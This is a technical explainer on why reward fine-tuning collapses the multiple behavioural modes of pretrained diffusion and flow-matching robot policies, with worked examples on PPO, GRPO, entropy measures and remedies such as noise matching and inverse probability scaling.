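# How reward fine-tuning removes behaviours from pretrained generative policies, and methods for keeping them

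## Generative policies, behavioural modes and how they are counted

Reward fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning to further train a model that has already learned from examples. In robotics, the model is often a generative policy, a neural network that turns random noise into movements. Such a network can reproduce several distinct ways of doing one task, called behavioural modes. Fine-tuning on a reward often removes all but one of these modes, a loss researchers call mode collapse.

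A robot arm might have to touch a ball behind a bar. If people have guided it around both sides, a network trained to imitate them might go left in about half of its runs and right in the rest. If an engineer then fine-tunes the network for speed and the left route is slightly shorter, the arm could end up going left every time. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, simulated a task much like this one, and both routes survived ordinary fine-tuning. But in a harder task with 24 routes past a group of obstacles, most routes vanished, probably because the shorter ones earned their reward sooner.

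The loss of a behaviour can go unnoticed until conditions change. If a box blocks the arm's path on the left, the arm fails on every attempt, although it could once find a way round. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of failure on three simulated legged bodies. It compared a standard policy with a set of five deliberately different ones after adding an obstacle, pushing on a joint or switching off some motors. The varied set did as well as the standard policy or better in every test, though nearly everything failed under the strongest disturbances. On one body, the policy that scored best without disturbance came fourth of five under a moderate push, so keeping only the best performer would have been a poor choice. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (Wang, Liu and Pan, 2025)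 found much the same in mazes. When the shortest paths were blocked or half the goals were removed, the policy with the most varied routes recovered best.

Both groups allowed five tries, which affects the size of the benefit. If a robot picks one of two routes at random and one is blocked, it fails half the time on a single attempt, but it has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts. A robot that can take only the blocked route has no chance of getting through, regardless of the number of attempts.

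### Policies, returns and imitation

Reinforcement learning divides a task into time steps. At each step the robot is in a state, a list of numbers that describes the situation. In the ball task of Longhini and colleagues, the state holds the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the poses (positions and orientations) of the hand, the ball and the bar. The robot then takes an action, which in this task is six numbers specifying a small shift and rotation of the hand. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution π(a | s) over actions a for each state s. One run of the policy is a rollout, or episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

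Each action earns a reward, possibly zero. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is just below 1; Longhini and colleagues set it to 0.99. If the arm earns a reward of 1 for touching the ball and nothing before that, a left route of 60 steps has a return of about 0.55, and a right route of 80 steps has a return of about 0.45. Both routes succeed, but the left one has a higher return because it is shorter.

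Training rarely starts from scratch. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a network to pairs of states and correct actions from human demonstrations. The obvious method, which is to have the network output one action and penalise its squared distance from the demonstrated one, works badly where two actions are correct. If half the demonstrators step left, coded as −1, and half step right, coded as +1, the average penalty for an output a is ½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1. This is smallest at a = 0, which leads straight into the bar. If 70% of the demonstrators go left, the output with the lowest penalty moves only to −0.4, which may still hit the bar.

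*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm, where two separate sets of joint angles can put the hand in the same place but their average may put it somewhere else. Networks do not always average the options, however. In a two-dimensional navigation test in *MARS Policy* (Jia, An et al., 2026), a network without random input tended to settle on one route and only sometimes ran into an obstacle, but it lost the second route in either case.

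### From noise to a sequence of actions

A generative policy avoids the problem by taking a random input as well as the state. The best-known design is the diffusion policy from *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It produces a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, in the following steps.

1. The robot reads its sensors.
2. A random number generator fills a chunk with Gaussian noise. With four actions of six numbers each, as in the ball task, that makes 24 random numbers.
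3. A network looks at the observation and the noisy chunk and estimates which part of the chunk is noise.
4. The program subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales the result and, in the original version, adds a little fresh noise.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a fixed number of times, with less noise at each pass, until a clean chunk remains.
6. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, reads its sensors again and starts over with new noise.

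To train the network, Chi and colleagues take a chunk from a demonstration, add a known amount of noise and penalise the squared error of the network's prediction of that noise. The network therefore learns an average again, but the average now depends on the noisy chunk. In the example with two correct actions, −1 and +1, the average clean action for a noisy value of 0.5 is about 0.12 when the noise is strong (standard deviation 2) and about 0.96 when it is weak (standard deviation 0.5). A sample that starts slightly to the right of centre therefore drifts right, slowly at first, and ends close to +1, while one that starts slightly to the left ends close to −1.

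The starting noise thus helps determine which behaviour comes out. Chi and colleagues identify the fresh noise of step 4 as a second source of variety, since it can still push a sample from one side to the other. In a common variant of the sampler that leaves out the fresh noise, the starting noise fully determines the action for a given state, so the robot can be controlled by choosing the noise. This starting noise is called the latent noise, written w. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, uses latent noise in the same way. Its network learns a velocity that carries each noise sample along a path to an action, and different samples lead to different actions.

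A policy that can hold several modes may not do so in practice. Datres and colleagues found little of this variety in standard robot benchmarks.

### Training on reward

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by trial and error. The current policy runs for a while, and for each action it took the program estimates an advantage: how much more return the action brought than a second network, the critic, expected from that state. The update then changes the policy's parameters in the direction given by the average of

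∇ log π(a | s) × advantage,

which makes better-than-expected actions more probable and worse-than-expected ones less so. The average runs only over actions that the policy actually took. Once the arm has stopped going right, no data arrive that could make going right more likely again.

Most of the robot experiments discussed here use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO computes the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. It multiplies the action's advantage by this ratio, and separately by the ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, then maximises the smaller product. Longhini and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the objective stops increasing once a good action's probability has risen by 20% or a bad action's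 has fallen by 20%.

The clip discourages large single updates but doesn't limit the total change from many small ones, because each round compares the policy with the one from the previous round rather than with the pretrained policy. An action that loses a fifth of its remaining probability in each of 20 rounds ends with about 1% of its original probability.

Diffusion policies are harder to fine-tune because the probability of a finished action has no simple formula. The usual workarounds are to train the denoising steps themselves, add a small learned correction to the output, or learn which noise to feed in.

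### Modes belong to whole trajectories

A policy can take different actions in the same state and still show only one behaviour. Many robot arms have seven joints, but six numbers fix the position and orientation of the hand, so the elbow can swing outwards or inwards while the hand follows the same path. A policy that mixes the two has two clearly different actions in each state, but the hand does the task in only one way. Longhini and colleagues use such an arm to argue for comparing the states a policy visits rather than the actions it takes.

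What counts as a mode depends partly on what the tester chooses to measure. If a shelf stands beside a robot arm, for example, the position of the elbow may decide whether the arm gets through, so Datres and colleagues treat separate joint solutions as alternatives worth keeping.

In practice, researchers list the possible behaviours. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3IL, a set of simulated tasks in which every success has a label, such as the order in which the robot stacks three blocks. In the Avoiding task, the robot's hand must cross a line without touching any of six obstacles. There are 24 routes, and the dataset has four demonstrations of each. Longhini and colleagues rebuilt this task for their 24-route test, using a hand-written rule to assign each trajectory to a route.

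The latent noise is not itself a mode, because the policy draws new noise for every chunk while a route lasts for the whole episode. The policy stays on a route mostly because of the state. Once the hand is well to the left of the bar, for example, going left is the only sensible continuation. Near a junction, the next draw can still reverse the choice. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) measured this on the Avoiding task. With independent noise for each chunk, the route changed in the middle of an obstacle stage in 4.0% of successive pairs of chunks. Aligning the noise between chunks lowered this to 3.2%, and success rose from 73% to 79%.

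### Four measures

For a task with K modes, let pᵢ be the share of episodes in mode i and sᵢ the success rate within that mode. Longhini and colleagues report four numbers.

- Success is the share of all episodes that succeed, or the sum of pᵢsᵢ.
- Mode-averaged success is the plain average of the sᵢ. Every mode counts equally, and a mode that never occurs counts as zero.
- Mode coverage is the number of modes with sᵢ of at least 0.8.
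- Mode entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided here by log K. It is 0 when every episode falls in one mode and 1 when all modes occur equally often.

Here is an invented policy with four modes and 1,000 episodes.

| Mode | Episodes | Successes | Success rate | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 700 | 1.0 | yes |
| B | 200 | 180 | 0.9 | yes |
| C | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | no |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

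Success is 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. Mode-averaged success is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 60%. Coverage is 2 of 4. The entropy is 0.80, roughly that of a policy that uses 2.2 modes equally often. Dividing it by log 4, which is 1.39, gives about 0.58.

If further training pushes every episode into mode A, the success rate, which is the usual measure of improvement, rises to 100%. But mode-averaged success falls to 25%, coverage to 1 of 4 modes, and entropy to 0.

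None of the other three numbers is enough on its own either. Entropy ignores success, so a policy that tries all four modes equally and fails every time scores a perfect 1. Coverage depends on a threshold, so mode C could improve from 50% to 79% without changing it. Estimates for rare modes are also unreliable. Longhini and colleagues run 1,024 episodes per evaluation, so a route that the policy takes 1% of the time appears about ten times, and one more failure lowers its measured success rate by about ten points.

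Entropy can also be high when a policy has only one route from each starting position, as Jia and colleagues point out in the D3IL paper. Suppose an arm always goes left when it starts a little left of centre and always goes right otherwise. Its entropy over many episodes is close to 1, but a box blocking its route from a given start stops it, just as it stops the fully collapsed policy. Jia and colleagues therefore run many episodes from each of a fixed set of starting states, compute the entropy for each start separately and average the results, which gives 0 for this arm. Longhini and colleagues pool all episodes, so some of the entropy they report may come from varied starting positions.

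## Do pretrained policies contain the modes? Push-T and the robot benchmarks

Reward fine-tuning can only remove a mode that the pretrained policy has. Imitation alone sometimes loses modes, even when the demonstrations are balanced between them. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Push-T, a standard simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In its test, the block starts half a turn from its target orientation, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise would work equally well.

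The 206 demonstrations included plenty that turned the block each way, and half of every training batch mirrored the other half. Zhang and colleagues trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seed, then ran each one 50 times from the same start. On average, a policy turned the block in its more common direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never turned it the other way. The more common direction varied between seeds, so neither direction had a built-in advantage, and a count pooled over all ten policies could have looked balanced.

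### Why the trained network loses a direction

To find out whether the sampling procedure was at fault, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a formula. For a noisy input x and noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible prediction of the clean action is a weighted average of the demonstrated actions aᵢ, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

This analytical denoiser is built directly from demonstrated chunks that shared one observation, without training. With the same denoising steps, it turned the block each way about equally often. Its outputs for 256 noise samples matched 174 different demonstrated chunks. The trained networks' outputs for the same noise matched only 2.6 on average, so their lack of variety came from what they had learned.

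Zhang and colleagues then moved the noisy input along the line between the centres of the two modes and measured how far the predicted action moved. At the noise level where the modes start to separate, the analytical denoiser's prediction moved by 4.29 and the trained network's by 0.24, or 5.6% as much.

The earlier example with two correct actions, −1 and +1, shows how such a weak response can remove a mode. With noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal prediction moves from −0.76 to +0.76 as the noisy input moves from −1 to +1. If a network has only 5.6% of that response, its prediction moves from −0.04 to +0.04. If its predictions are also shifted right by 0.1, they are positive for both inputs. Every sample then drifts right, and later denoising steps carry it to +1.

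Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to how training pairs noise with actions. Standard training draws the noise for each action chunk at random, so a noisy value of 0.5 may come from the action +1 with noise of −0.5 or from the action −1 with noise of +1.5. The network therefore gets conflicting targets for the same input, and minimising the squared error pushes its prediction towards their average. Robot actions have relatively few numbers and their modes lie close together, so noisy values from different modes overlap over a wide range of noise levels.

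Averaging doesn't have to cause collapse. The analytical denoiser also averages, but its prediction shifts towards one mode as the noise falls. A trained network has to learn this shift from limited data. If it learns the shift too weakly, which mode survives can depend on chance differences in training.

### Matching noise to actions

The remedy changes only how noise samples are paired with action chunks. For each batch of chunks, the program draws an equal number of noise samples and uses Hungarian matching to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a batch holds the actions −1 and +1 and the noise samples −0.8 and +0.3. The program pairs −1 with −0.8 and +1 with +0.3, because the total distance is 0.9, compared with 3.1 for the opposite pairing. Over many batches, negative noise mostly goes with the left action and positive noise with the right one, which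 gives the network a cue for telling them apart. The method needs no mode labels and does not change how the policy runs after training.

In Push-T, the response range rose from 0.24 to 1.93. Zhang and colleagues also tested four simulated two-armed tasks and two tasks on a real humanoid robot. The modes in these tasks differ by which arm acts and sometimes by the direction of movement.

| Task | Modes | Seeds | Share of least-used mode, random → matched | Task score, random → matched |
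|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 10 | 2.4% → 35.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3 | 3.3% → 20.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 3 | 4.4% → 33.3% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 3 | 0% → 16.0% | 100% → 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 3 | 0% → 11.1% | 86.7% → 73.3% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 2 | 1 | 0% → 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 2 | 1 | 0% → 50% | 100% → 90% |

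The score is the success rate, except in Push-T, where it measures how much of the target the block covers. The least-used mode was used more often in every task, but the score fell in five of the seven. In Rotate QR Code, the recovered mode succeeded in only 40% of its attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network was still learning this mode when they tested it.

Only Push-T has enough seeds to show how much the result varies. Its standard error of 7.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between individual policies, so some of them must still have been strongly lopsided. The humanoid results come from one trained policy per method and at most 20 runs each, so the drop from 75% to 60% is a difference of three runs.

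Timing also mattered, because the collapse develops gradually during imitation. In Push-T, 65% of runs took the dominant direction when matching began at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), compared with 77% when it began at epoch 100. Matching from the start gave about the same balance as starting at epoch 50 but lowered the task score to 90%.

### Why smooth maps struggle with many modes

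Datres and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies however the policy was trained. If the map from noise to actions has Lipschitz constant L (roughly, its steepest slope), moving the noise by a distance r changes the action by at most L × r. If the modes are at least Δ apart, noise that leads to one mode must therefore be at least Δ/L away from noise that leads to another. The noise in between produces actions that belong to no mode, such as moving straight into the bar. Gaussian noise has nonzero density everywhere, so the policy always has some probability of producing these actions.

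To work out how much, give each mode's noise region a margin of width Δ/2L. The margins of different modes cannot overlap. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A region with probability τ then has, together with its margin, a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + Δ/2L), by a result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so N modes with a probability of at least τ each require

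N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + Δ/2L) ≤ 1.

Suppose up to 20% of the policy's samples can fall between modes and the rest are divided equally among the modes. L must then be at least 2.0Δ for two modes, 3.0Δ for four, and 4.5Δ for sixteen. Allowing fewer samples between modes requires a much larger L, about 20Δ for two modes with 49% of the samples each.

A policy whose map is too smooth must therefore produce invalid actions or lose modes. A policy with only one mode needs no gap, which fits the Push-T policies, which barely responded to the noise and nearly always turned the block the same way but still scored 95%. Datres and colleagues warn that keeping networks smooth, as engineers often do to stabilise training, may encourage this kind of collapse.

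They saw the other outcome, invalid actions, in simulated navigation. In one task with 2 routes and another with 4, flow-matching policies had steep transitions between routes and nearly always succeeded. In two tasks with 16 routes, transitions were much less steep relative to the distance between routes. The policies still reached nearly all routes, but about half of the noise values tested between two routes gave invalid paths, and fewer than half of the runs succeeded.

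### How many modes the benchmarks contain

Push-T with a half-turned block is an unusually clear choice between two modes. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in standard robot datasets to see how common such choices are. For a given state, their program finds similar states in other demonstrations, collects the actions that followed, fits a smooth probability distribution to them and counts its peaks, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On the navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, it found 2.0, 4.0, 16.0 and 15.9.

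They also compared a flow-matching policy with plain regression, which outputs one action and uses no noise. The table gives the scores at the end of training. The Push-T and Kitchen scores come from the versions in which the policy receives exact positions instead of camera images.

| Benchmark | Estimated modes per state | Regression | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
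| Kitchen (several chores, in varying order) | 1.14 | 2.76 of 4 | 2.53 of 4 |
| UR3 BlockPush (two blocks to two goals) | 1.14 | 1.99 of 2 | 0.47 of 2 |
| LIBERO (chores with written instructions) | 1.01 | 94% | 92% |
| Meta-World (varied arm tasks) | 1.04 | 58% | 34% |
| Tissue grasping (real surgical robot) | 1.47 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Regression did about as well as flow matching or better on every simulated benchmark in the table except Push-T. With camera images, however, flow matching was also far ahead in Kitchen, scoring 2.33 out of 4 against regression's 0.53. Other generative designs also beat regression on some benchmarks. The table therefore shows that a policy can often do well on these benchmarks without representing several modes, but not that regression is the best choice.

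The tissue task is different because Datres and colleagues built two modes into it. The robot had to grasp a model bowel on one side or the other of a delicate area, and the 90 demonstrations were split equally between the sides. Regression averaged the two sides and grasped the delicate area in all 20 runs. Another generative policy had collapsed to one side but still succeeded 17 times, so its success rate did not show that it had lost a mode.

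The estimates for the simulated benchmarks are averages over many states, so they can hide a few states that offer a real choice. An average of 1.07 could mean that 7% of states offer two modes and the rest only one. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at junctions. *PRISM* (2026) describes such a pattern in Push-T, where most demonstrations push the same way when the robot starts near a corner of the T but split between left and right when it starts near the centre. Jia and colleagues' *MARS Policy* uses the same idea, adding noise mainly where the demonstrations diverge.

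Even at such junctions, trained policies may show only one mode. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression with flow matching on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly high-precision ones. They then picked states where several actions seemed equally good and drew many samples from the flow policies. In Push-T, with the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, every sample went to the same side. In Kitchen and in a precise tool-hanging task, the samples formed no separate groups.

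They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. The Push-T score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, and the drops on the other two tasks were similarly small. If the samples had been split between left and right, the average should often have failed, as it does with the bar.

A regression policy makes no random choices, but its runs can still look varied when they start from different positions. Pan and colleagues found that in Kitchen, regression completed the chores in about as many different orders as flow matching did. Datres and colleagues measured the entropy of these orders and got 3.4 bits for regression and 3.1 for flow matching. All of the regression policy's variety comes from differences in the situations it meets, and pooled entropy includes that variety, which is the weakness described earlier.

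### Sparse data or random pairing?

Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data. A camera image or a long list of joint positions almost never repeats exactly, so each observation in the dataset comes with a single action. A network can fit such data by switching abruptly from going left to going right as the observation changes slightly, without producing both for the same observation. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations works like a lookup table, finding the most similar training image and repeating the action stored with it.

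*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in an artificial task with four equally good actions. When 1,000 examples covered 1,000 observations with one action each, the trained policy had a mode entropy of 0 at the observations it had trained on, and drawing more samples barely helped. When 1,000 examples covered 10 observations with 100 actions each, the entropy was 1. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was enough, because the network could learn from neighbouring observations.

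Sparse data cannot fully explain Zhang and colleagues' Push-T result, though. Their analytical denoiser drew on at least 174 different demonstrated chunks for a single observation, and the networks still collapsed. Random pairing cannot fully explain it either, because Chia and colleagues recovered all four modes evenly with standard diffusion training, and Jia and colleagues' flow-matching policy kept all four routes in a navigation task. None of these experiments varied both data density and pairing, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

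*MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that collapse is a matter of degree. It proves that an ideal flow-matching policy gives each mode its own region of noise, whose probability exactly matches the mode's probability in the data. In the paper's trained policies, these regions existed but were noticeably entangled. Limited or unbalanced data, a limited slope and too few sampling steps all blur the boundaries between regions, and the policy may then favour one mode or lose another.

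### Measuring the modes before fine-tuning

Missing modes limit what later training on reward can achieve. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) shows theoretically that ordinary imitation can fail to cover the demonstrator's actions, and it treats this coverage as a minimum requirement for effective fine-tuning. Chia and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated truck-unloading task, where a robot chooses which of four boxes to pick up and how. They trained one policy on ordinary demonstrations and another on the same number of examples, but with ten alternative actions for each recorded state. They then fine-tuned both by repeatedly trying several actions and imitating the best ones. The first policy succeeded more often but hardly unloaded any faster, probably because its candidate actions were too similar. The second improved on both measures. However, collecting its data took about 30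 times as much computation and required a simulated demonstrator that could be queried repeatedly from the same state.

An experiment on reward fine-tuning therefore needs a count of the pretrained policy's modes, taken from fixed starting states and with several training seeds. The results of Longhini and colleagues, for example, can only be interpreted alongside the mode counts of their pretrained policies. The count also has to come from the exact checkpoint that is fine-tuned. In UR3 BlockPush, the flow policy of Datres and colleagues completed the task in varied orders at epoch 200, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, but by epoch 1,000 the entropy was 0 and the score had fallen sharply.

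A small number of runs can also miss a mode that the policy contains. A mode with a probability of 5% per run has a 46% chance of not appearing in 15 runs, and reward training could still strengthen it if it appeared later.

Without such a count, it's easy to blame the reward for a loss that happened earlier. Suppose a pretrained Push-T policy turns the block one way in 97.6% of runs, and the fine-tuned policy does so in every run. Someone who assumed the pretrained policy was as balanced as its data would conclude that the reward had cut the mode entropy from 1 to 0, when imitation had already reduced it to 0.16.

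## Why maximising expected reward favours one outcome: a three-outcome example

A policy that holds several modes can still lose them during training on reward, even if the modes are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a model that can be solved by hand. They treat a whole episode as one choice among a few outcomes, such as passing the bar on the left, passing it on the right or hitting it. Their equation shows how a common success can crowd out a rarer one, but it doesn't support their conclusion that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable.

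### How reward changes the probabilities

Each outcome i has a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

If outcome i earns a reward rᵢ, the expected reward is J = Σₖ pₖrₖ. Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to its effect on J. Raising zᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and reduces every other pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Adding up these effects gives

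∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ pₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢaᵢ,

where r̄ is the policy's average reward and aᵢ is the outcome's advantage. The softmax denominators cancel in the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ, so its logarithm is zᵢ − zⱼ. If the scores follow the gradient in very small steps, this log-ratio changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns only from outcomes it produces. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage but one comes up twice as often, its score rises twice as fast.

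### Two successes and a failure

Suppose outcomes A and B both succeed and earn 1, while C fails and earns 0. The average reward at the start is 0.8.

| Outcome | Reward | Probability p | Advantage a | p × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The log-ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, although the two are equally good. B's probability first rises to about 0.31, because both successful outcomes gain probability from C, and then declines. The values below come from the equations' exact solution. One unit of time corresponds to ten updates with a step size of 0.1.

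| Time | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.020 | 3 |
| 510 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 69,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | below 0.00001 | 99 |

Most of B's decline comes after the success rate is already close to 100%. Between times 32 and 510, the success rate rises only from 98.0% to 99.9%, but B's probability falls from 24.5% to 10%. Stopping at 98% would have kept both modes common.

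### How fast the gap grows

Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their claims that the feedback works even when all rewards are equal and that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially. If A, B and C all earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change on average. The same is true once C has disappeared. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) make this point about language models trained on right and wrong answers, where every policy that gives only right answers has the maximum expected reward, however it divides its probability among them.

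The push towards A therefore depends on how often the policy still fails. A and B each have an advantage equal to p_C, so the log-ratio log(p_A/p_B) grows at the rate p_C(p_A − p_B). Once A dominates, p_C falls roughly as 1/(2t), where t is time. The log-ratio then grows like half the logarithm of t, so p_A/p_B grows like the square root of t, rather than exponentially as it would if the log-ratio grew at a constant rate.

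*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives a general version of this law and shows that collapse can be much faster under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that is common in language-model training. GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As failures become rare, the standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it keeps the updates larger than they would otherwise be. The ratio of A to B then grows in proportion to time. In the example, it reaches 9 at time 33 instead of 510, and 99 at time 380 instead of 69,000.

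Having more failing outcomes also speeds up the collapse. With 17 failing outcomes instead of one, Rad and colleagues' formula gives a ratio that grows like t^0.94 under the ordinary gradient and t^1.9 under GRPO. Each failing outcome is rarer and so loses probability more slowly, which keeps the advantage of the successes positive for longer.

### Equal outcomes under other training rules

The ordinary gradient measures the size of an update by how much the scores change. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. For a softmax choice, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, set out, this simply raises each score at the rate rᵢ. The log-ratio of two outcomes then changes at the rate

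rᵢ − rⱼ,

which is zero for equally good outcomes. In the example, A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3 and end at 62.5% and 37.5%, while C vanishes exponentially.

Ordinary and natural gradient ascent maximise the same expected reward, so the objective alone cannot explain why one of two equally rewarded outcomes disappears. Sinha and colleagues' summary describes a log-ratio that changes in proportion to the reward difference and leads to exponential divergence. The natural gradient behaves this way, but their theorem is about the ordinary gradient.

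*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) extends the result to tasks with many steps. It studies a simple natural-gradient method that starts with all actions equally likely. With high probability, the method's policy stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy that chooses equally among all the best actions. This divergence becomes infinite if the method's policy drops any of those actions completely. However, the limit is ln k + 1/(1 − γ)² for k actions and discount γ, which is more than 10,000 for a discount of 0.99. A policy could stay within that limit and still make one of the best actions far too rare ever to appear in practice.

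Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for spreading out probability, which changes the objective, as a KL penalty does. If the bonus is τ times the entropy of the outcomes, the best policy has probabilities proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ), so equally good outcomes are equally likely. With τ = 0.2, A and B would each end at 49.8% and C at 0.3%. The best policy therefore keeps both A and B, although Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse occurs regardless of entropy regularisation. However, the bonus rewards variety among failures too. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, a stronger bonus kept the correct answers varied but also moved more probability to wrong ones.

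It is unclear which equation better describes the robot experiments. Mei and colleagues call the natural gradient a prototype for PPO, so PPO may favour the more common of two equal modes less than the ordinary gradient does. But both equations are only rough guides, because PPO also clips its updates and a neural network shares its parameters across many states.

### Random drift

The equations so far describe average changes, but training estimates these averages from a limited number of attempts. Suppose A and B are equally likely and a batch contains eight successes. The chance of a 4–4 split is 27%, so most such batches favour one of them by luck. The ordinary gradient then amplifies the difference as long as some attempts still fail.

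Lochab and colleagues tested this with GRPO on a softmax choice among 20 outcomes, three of them correct. When the three correct outcomes started out equally likely, one came to dominate in all five training runs. It was the first outcome in three runs and each of the others in one. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, the most likely one dominated every time. The collapse was strong but incomplete, with the entropy among the correct outcomes still at 32% of its maximum after 300 steps.

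A rare success may also be missing from most groups of attempts. If its probability is 1%, it has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight. When it doesn't appear, its share falls as the other successes gain probability. Rad and colleagues show that random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so running four times as many attempts halves them, but the average push towards the more common success remains.

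Sampling can undermine the natural gradient too. Mei and colleagues analyse a version that samples one outcome at a time and divides its reward by its probability to keep the average correct. If B is sampled when its probability is 0.3, its score rises by 3.3 times the step size while the other scores don't change, so B is more likely to be sampled again. They prove that the policy can therefore settle on any outcome that earns some reward, even an inferior one.

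*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states a stronger theorem for the ordinary gradient. According to the theorem, when there are several equally good outcomes and one bad one, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, end up with a single outcome with probability 1. The proof has a gap, at least for REINFORCE, because it requires the odds against the leading outcome to fall on average at every step. Those odds rise slightly on average when two successes have probabilities of 90% and 10% and failures have practically disappeared. The simulations of Lochab and colleagues are therefore better evidence than this theorem that chance can start a collapse.

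### Shorter routes earn more

So far A and B have had the same reward. In robot tasks, discounting often makes the rewards unequal, as it did for the two routes to the ball. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success after 100 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, and one after 130 steps is worth 0.271, or 26% less.

Because of this difference, the short route can gain probability faster even when the policy starts out taking the long one more often. Suppose the policy takes the long route in 50% of episodes, takes the short one in 30%, and fails in the other 20%. The average return is then 0.245, so p × a is 0.036 for the short route and 0.013 for the long one.

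Training also keeps shifting probability towards the short route after the policy has stopped failing. If the policy always succeeds and takes each route half the time, the short route has an advantage of 0.0475 and the long one has an advantage of −0.0475. The natural gradient doesn't prevent this shift either, because the returns differ. Under it, the ratio of the short route's probability to the long route's doubles about every seven units of time.

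Here, maximising expected return requires losing a mode. Splitting evenly between the two routes has an expected return of 0.318, 13% below the 0.366 for always taking the shorter one, although both policies succeed 100% of the time. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would reduce the difference in return between the routes from 26% to 3%, but always taking the shorter route would still be the only optimum.

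### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The program treats that probability as a constant when it computes the gradient. With rᵢ/pᵢ in place of rᵢ, the average reward becomes Σₖ pₖ(rₖ/pₖ) = R, the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. Each score then changes at the rate

pᵢ(rᵢ/pᵢ − R) = rᵢ − pᵢR.

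The scores stop changing when pᵢ = rᵢ/R, so the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches this distribution from any starting point. This happens because rᵢ − pᵢR is also the gradient of Σₖ rₖ log pₖ, which makes IPS equivalent to imitating a dataset that contains each outcome in proportion to its reward.

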